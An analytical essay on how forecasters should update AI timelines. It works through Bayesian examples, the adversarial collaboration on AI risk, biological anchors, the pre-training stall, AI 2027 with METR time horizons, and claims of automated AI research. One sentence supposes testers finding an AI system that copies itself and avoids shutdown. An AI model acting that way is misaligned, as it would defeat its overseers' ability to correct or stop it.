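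Forecasters usually report a median arrival year, partly because an average doesn't exist for someone who thinks transformative AI might never come. But medians are less informative about whether someone is updating correctly, because they don't have to obey conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance to arrival in 2030 and a 55% chance to arrival in 2060, so her median is 2060. She is waiting for a result that has an 88% chance of raising the 45% to 51% and a 12% chance of lowering it to 1%. Weighted by their chances, these average 45%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. She is therefore updating correctly, even though she is 88% sure that her median will soon move 30 years earlier.

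The median date in the AI Impacts surveys has moved 19 years earlier since 2016. The Metaculus date for general AI also moved earlier in the early 2020s, after striking advances in machine learning. Critics complained that better forecasters would have seen the change coming, and they may be right, but a series of median dates can't prove it. A record of the probability of arrival by one fixed year, such as 2040, would be a much fairer test.

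### When long timelines became short

What people mean by "long" and "short" timelines has shifted as well. In *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that what now passes for a long timeline would once have been a short one. She recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines said there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. Ord cites Erdil as a good example of someone with long timelines today, and Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

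The forum post *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* quotes Toner's main piece of evidence, which is that in 2016 one writer spent 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. A commenter on the post thought the change in views was mostly confined to people in technology. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes".

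Suppose someone in 2016 gave advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and now gives it 50%. By the rule, they should have thought in 2016 that there was at most a 20% chance of their credence ever reaching 50%. One such change is unremarkable. If a whole field made it, that is still only one surprising event, because its members were responding to the same models. Toner's observation therefore can't show that they had all been reasoning badly.

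Timelines won't necessarily keep getting shorter. Someone whose credence rose from 10% to 50% over the last few years, and who therefore expects it to reach 70% in two years, should either raise it now or explain what could lower it. Toner's point is most useful for rechecking practical decisions. Someone who dismissed preparations in 2016 because they thought advanced AI was 30 years away should check whether they would still dismiss them if it were 20 years away.

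### Eight weeks of argument

Participants in the most thorough experiment on AI disagreements hardly changed their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experiment in full. This follow-up to the persuasion tournament brought together 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 people concerned about AI (safety researchers and generalists who knew the field). The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Although the question was about risk, participants had to decide how far to update on an argument, just as a reader of a persuasive essay on timelines must.

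For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, forecast and argued on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read Karnofsky's series on the most important century and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, the questions whose answers by 2030 would change the participants' minds.

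| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments or the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one cited a better understanding of the evidence under debate, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Much of the small convergence between the two groups was therefore a response to the news.

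Someone at 25% should expect a total movement of about 0.19 before learning the answer, and going to 20% accounts for only about 1% of that. Such a small change doesn't prove stubbornness, since the question stays open until 2100 and most of the evidence may come late. The participants expected to learn little by 2030. To show how informative the better cruxes were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned person at 25% who gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. That person would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, for a weighted average of 25%. The expected movement is about 0.009, or 5% of the total.

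Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement. Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate of the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

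The deeper differences were about what to expect by default. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to many large animals after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were very useful for forecasting. The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations, such as independent testers finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

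Scholars in other fields seem to find such projects somewhat more persuasive. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. But they could usually run a new experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

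In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one commenter suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because they were predicting a break with history. Another accepted this but thought that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records was an extremely strong sign that a long argument wasn't good enough. The strength of that sign depends on how the sceptics would have responded to a sound argument. If they distrust every argument with several steps, they would have stayed near 0.1% whether or not this one was sound, so their refusal to move is weak evidence against it.

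## Four arguments worked through

The sceptics and the concerned participants were arguing about the year 2100, so nobody can yet say which side should have moved further. Some other arguments were about the next few years, and we can already partly check them against events. Four of these, from 2020 to 2026, each persuaded many people to change their timelines. Each update is worth judging both by what a reader could have known at the time and by what followed, because a sensible update can still turn out badly.

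### Biological anchors (2020)

Cotra's 2020 report estimated when a company would be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. She began with several guesses at this amount, which she called anchors. One started from the computation a human brain performs. Another added up the computation performed by the brains of all the animals in our evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her weight across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low. To forecast the year in which the requirement would be met, she then projected the price of computation, companies' willingness to pay for it, and improvements in algorithms, which let a model learn the same thing with less computation.

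In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander gives the report's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The report used mostly known facts, but its method of calculating a date from them was new. The calculation assumed that larger versions of existing methods would probably be enough, and anyone who thought transformative AI was centuries away now had to explain which step was wrong.

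Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to the whole method. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at the same time. Such supercomputers arrived in 2008 without human-level AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AI by asking when we could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing computation was just as useless, because brains and AI systems use it very differently.

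He also thought the report's forecast would predictably be too late. AI requires less computation as people learn more about how to build it, so an estimate based on today's methods will usually be too high. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that she could get any date by adjusting that figure. He also didn't believe that researchers could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using only methods from 2017 and about twice the computation, though her figure implied they could.

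Alexander's 2022 review found the doubts about the method persuasive, but concluded that they mostly made the forecast less certain rather than earlier. His February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used John Crox's comparison of a later version of the model with real data. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, but she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. With some smaller errors, this meant that effective computation, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

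Alexander estimates that the model requires about a trillionfold growth. At a steady 3.6-fold a year, that would take roughly 22 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms cuts the time to about 13 years, and correcting all the figures cuts it to just under 12. When Crox put the real growth rates into the later model, the forecast date was 2030.

Readers could have spotted this weak step in 2020, because Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Using the paper's rate would only have cut the 22 years to 18. The larger problem was that the paper had measured progress on an easy task.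 Later research found that progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks, where more improvements are still available.

One forecaster who changed the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time remembers getting a median of around 2030. This could mean that the framework was good and one input was bad, or that a model with so many uncertain settings mostly returns the date its user already believed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* leans towards the second view. It argues that estimating the computation required was the hard part, and notes that Kokotajlo, who praised the model, replaced that part with his own estimates.

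Cotra's 2022 update raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, from 15% two years earlier, and moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She calculated that the first change implied a likelihood ratio of about 3. Some of the change came from data, since larger models had kept improving and had beaten forecasts on several benchmarks. She also found that her starting figure for computation per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. But the reason she ranked highest was an argument that automating AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. She had previously assumed that AI would have to automate almost all of science.

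She named pressures on her judgement in both directions. She was reluctant to move far because a large change would make her earlier report look less reasonable. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and in two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early. Her two years of evidence and thought produced a ratio of 3, which is a useful comparison for anyone inclined to give a single essay a ratio of 16.

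In 2020, the report justified a substantial update for people who had never taken transformative AI this century seriously. It was a poor reason to rule out transformative AI within 15 years, since its weakest input could easily move the date by a decade. It now looks, in late 2026, as if readers should have moved further towards early dates than the report did. Alexander says a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. That is a little strong, because the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still gave a date of 2050 in the spring, though for a demanding kind of AGI.

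### The stall in pre-training (2024)

Language models get most of their knowledge from pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. For years, companies improved their models mainly by making this stage bigger. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Other outlets reported disappointing results inside the leading companies. Many readers concluded that AGI was further away than they had thought.

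The reports that pre-training had stalled contained new data, although it was second-hand and nobody outside the companies could check it. The weak step was inferring from a stall that AGI was further off. Anyone who expected AGI soon only because they thought pre-training would keep getting better should have changed their mind. But for AGI to arrive soon, pre-training only had to produce models good enough for other kinds of training to turn them into competent AI researchers.

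Suppose a reader gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, with 12 points for bigger pre-training alone and 8 for other training methods. If pre-training alone can't produce it, the reader's credence should fall to 8/88, or about 9%. If they thought the reports had a 60% chance of being right about this, they should have moved to 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 13%. A reader who gave only 4 of the 20 points to pre-training alone would have ended at about 18%.

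Readers of the Reuters report already had good reason to give other methods plenty of weight, because OpenAI had released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, two months earlier. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, shows what happened next using an Epoch AI index that combines about 40 benchmarks. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, then two to three times faster. Other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. Even on the most pessimistic reading, Wiblin says, AI was advancing as fast in late 2025 as it ever had.

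People made a similar argument in 2025. Reasoning models hadn't generalised as well as people hoped, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were too unreliable to be very useful. Several prominent researchers thought AI was missing something basic, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and said it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin had just finished researching a video about why timelines were getting longer, which he says may be the worst-timed thing he has published.

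As far as he knows, nobody had removed any of the supposed obstacles. He thinks more data and computation had simply made mistakes rarer, until handing a task to an agent became quicker than doing it oneself. Small improvements can have this effect on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. People who tried agents in October and December could easily have thought they were seeing a breakthrough.

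Greenblatt's forecast changed less than the public mood did. During 2025 his median for the full automation of AI research moved about two years later, from early 2032 to early 2034, and he complained that people were exaggerating the change. A shift of that size seems about right for a year of mixed evidence. A small update towards later dates was also reasonable in November 2024, but anyone who made it should have reversed most of it within months, as results from reasoning models came in. The claim about pre-training may have been correct, since companies got much of their later progress from other kinds of training, but the prediction that AI progress as a whole would slow was wrong.

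### *AI 2027* and METR's time horizons (2025)

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

*AI 2027* came out two weeks later. Its timeline model extended METR's trend to estimate when AI could replace human programmers, which the scenario places in early 2027. METR's measurements were new data, but the main argument, that skill at AI research would soon lead to AI's other capabilities, had already helped to persuade Demski. The month-by-month detail made the story vivid, but also let people check it.

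The year in the title was earlier than most of the authors expected. Kokotajlo at first gave AGI by 2027 about a 50% chance, and Lifland gave it 20–25%. In 2025 Lifland was asked how far people should update if time horizons were doubling every four months instead of seven. He thought people at 50% should lower their probability a bit, people near his own view should keep theirs, and people at 10% or less should probably raise theirs. A single likelihood ratio would move all three groups in the same direction, so his advice makes sense only if the groups had expected different things, for example if those at 50% had been counting on even faster progress.

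The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the timeline model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the doubling times (6 + 5.4 + 4.86 and so on) add up to 60 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after five years, whatever it was at the start.

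This makes the forecast surprisingly insensitive to AI's starting time horizon. Suppose AI can replace programmers once its time horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. It would get there in about 32 months from a horizon of one hour, and in about 52 months from a horizon of one second. With a constant doubling time of six months, it would take about 44 and 115 months respectively. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and titotal found little justification for that assumption in theory or in the historical data. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model.

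Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, makes a better argument for a curve of that kind. It points out that very long projects are usually bundles of shorter tasks. A team can't usefully divide the work of fixing one small bug, but it can divide a project that would take one person a year. If AI can reliably do tasks of 80 hours, teams of AI agents might be able to manage projects of almost any length. Her colleague Tom Cunningham therefore suggests measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. Cotra doubts that dividing up projects will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole, but she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software.

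New data soon made Cotra's own forecast look too low. In mid-January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February METR measured a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected time horizon was about 12 hours. She no longer found her forecast plausible and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. If she had used the rate from 2025 alone, one doubling every three and a half months, she would have predicted about 54 hours.

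The measurement was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of METR's tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and only five of those had measured human times. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once, and Cotra relied on this more than on the exact estimate.

The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts in both directions. They got later during 2025. Early in 2026 the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that, on the measures it could quantify, progress had gone at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that rate, automated programming would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of roughly 23, in early 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is the point at which a leading company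 would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount, partly because of newly tested models.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. The group now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers and less to time horizons, which is sensible when METR's tasks have become too easy for the models.

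Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, thinks the graph contains too many compounding errors to support any conclusion, and that "the proper update is zero". That would be right only if the graph were equally likely to look as it does whether or not transformative AI is near. Some of its known problems are much less serious than that. Wiblin notes that METR timed people who had never seen the code, and that somebody familiar with it might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. If METR had overestimated the length of every task tenfold, its time horizons would be about 3.3 doublings too long, which amounts to a delay of 13 months at the recent rate of one doubling every four months.

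A company would need high reliability before it could dismiss its engineers, and that would also take longer. In late 2025 Redwood Research extended the trend to the end of 2026 and projected that models would complete 16-hour tasks half the time, but only three-hour tasks 80% of the time. The difference is about 2.4 doublings, or another ten months. Wiblin adds that when models succeed at half the tasks of a given length, they typically never complete about a third of the tasks.

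Witkin's argument about what the graph measures is stronger. The graph covers well-specified programming problems, where AI companies can easily check answers and train their models on the results. Progress on messy work, such as running a laboratory, may follow a different curve, so adding more doublings can't correct for the difference. Even so, an update of zero is too small for a reader who hadn't realised how fast AI was improving at programming. It is nearly right for someone who had followed every new model closely, since the graph mostly summarises what they already knew.

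In April 2025, *AI 2027* justified a modest update towards early dates and a larger one towards the idea that AI research would be automated first. It was right about the direction, and AI has since become much better at programming. With three months of 2026 left, its dates are probably too early by a year or more, judging by its authors' own medians.

### Automated research (2026)

The newest argument is more about how transformative AI will arrive than when. Its conclusion is that if AI is already taking over AI research, an intelligence explosion may have begun. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which Wiblin cites for the claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, "is starting to happen across the industry".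 That month the company also said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work.

These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in looking advanced and used its own models to produce the 26%. But Amodei was calling for the industry to control its pace, so he probably wasn't trying to attract investors. The larger problem is that automated coding would still be two steps away from an intelligence explosion.

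One requirement is that faster coding makes research as a whole much faster. If programming takes up 40% of the work and AI makes it five times as fast, the total time falls to 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 68% of what it was, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, research would be only 1.7 times as fast until AI took over the rest. Wiblin makes the same point about Anthropic's staff, who spend a shrinking share of their time on programming as AI does more of it.

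The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of acceleration. In late 2025 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, noted that AI probably already wrote most of the code Anthropic's staff submitted, but the staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. By the following summer, even his own company, Anthropic, had reached only 80% by its own figure.

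The other step is that research has to speed up by more than it gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its efficiency doubles how much it completes in a month. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time, and progress will accelerate. If it takes three times as much research, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow. Experiments also need computer chips, so doubling the number of AI researchers may not double the research. Nobody can measure these quantities directly yet, because no laboratory runs without people.

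The pace of AI progress is better evidence about an intelligence explosion than the share of code written by AI. Anthropic itself reports no sustained doubling in that pace. The index Wiblin uses began rising faster when reasoning models arrived and has kept to the new rate since. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

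Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that an intelligence explosion will start by the end of 2028. They think the chance that AI would be writing most of a leading company's code by now is 90% if the explosion will start by then and 60% if it won't, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. They also think the chance that the pace would not have doubled yet is 70% if it will and 95% if it won't, a ratio of 0.74. The two ratios nearly cancel out, so the reader moves from 30% to 32%. If they had heard only about the code, they would have moved to 39%.

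Revenue growth needs similar care. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its early 2026 rate, it would equal the world's current output in early 2028. The growth shows that customers find the models useful, but it has to slow long before then unless AI transforms the economy. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2028 is therefore assuming the transformation they are trying to predict.

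Greenblatt has tried to make claims like Anthropic's testable. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt took this to mean a probability of about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%. He worked backwards from March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. Research engineers would have to work almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and AI would have to take over almost all of their work by December. He would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 16 to move from 6% to 50%.

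The evidence that did arrive moved him much less. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. AI had become much better than he expected at huge programming projects whose results are easy to check. He said the surprise was limited to tasks of that kind and described his estimates as unstable.

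In January, Cotra put the chance of full automation by the end of 2026 at 10%. She defined full automation as the point where a company could dismiss all its technical staff and progress would slow by only a quarter. Some forecasters she considered more bullish than herself told her 10% was too high. After Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again, because she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out full automation by then. The lack of such a trend is a reason to keep the probability above zero, but it isn't evidence that automation is close. By October the probability should be well below 10%, unless she had put most of it in the last few months of the year.

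Greenblatt was right to double his estimate for 2028 given what anyone knew in September, but that evidence didn't justify treating the intelligence explosion as already under way. It is too early to judge either view by results. A sustained doubling in the pace of progress would be strong evidence for Amodei's claim, but another rise in the share of code written by AI would add little.

### The four updates side by side

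| Argument | Weakest step | How far a forecaster moved | Reasonable update at the time | How it looks in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020): about even odds of transformative AI by 2052 | The rate of algorithmic progress | Cotra, by 2022: 15% to 35% for arrival by 2036 | Large for people who had ignored the possibility, with plenty of room left for early dates | Good framework, but probably too late because of one input |
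| Pre-training has stalled (2024): AGI is further away | That no other kind of training could take over | Greenblatt, over 2025: median for automated AI research two years later | Small, towards later dates | The premise may be right, but overall progress sped up |
| *AI 2027* and time horizons (2025): automated programming in early 2027 | From tidy programming tasks to real research, and the shape of the curve | Kokotajlo, in early 2026: median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Modest on the date, larger on the trajectory | Right about the direction, probably early by a year or more |
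| Automated research (2026): an intelligence explosion is starting | From faster coding to faster progress overall | Greenblatt, in 2026: about 15% to just under 30% for full automation by the end of 2028 | Moderate on automation, small on an explosion already under way | Undecided, with no sustained doubling in pace so far |
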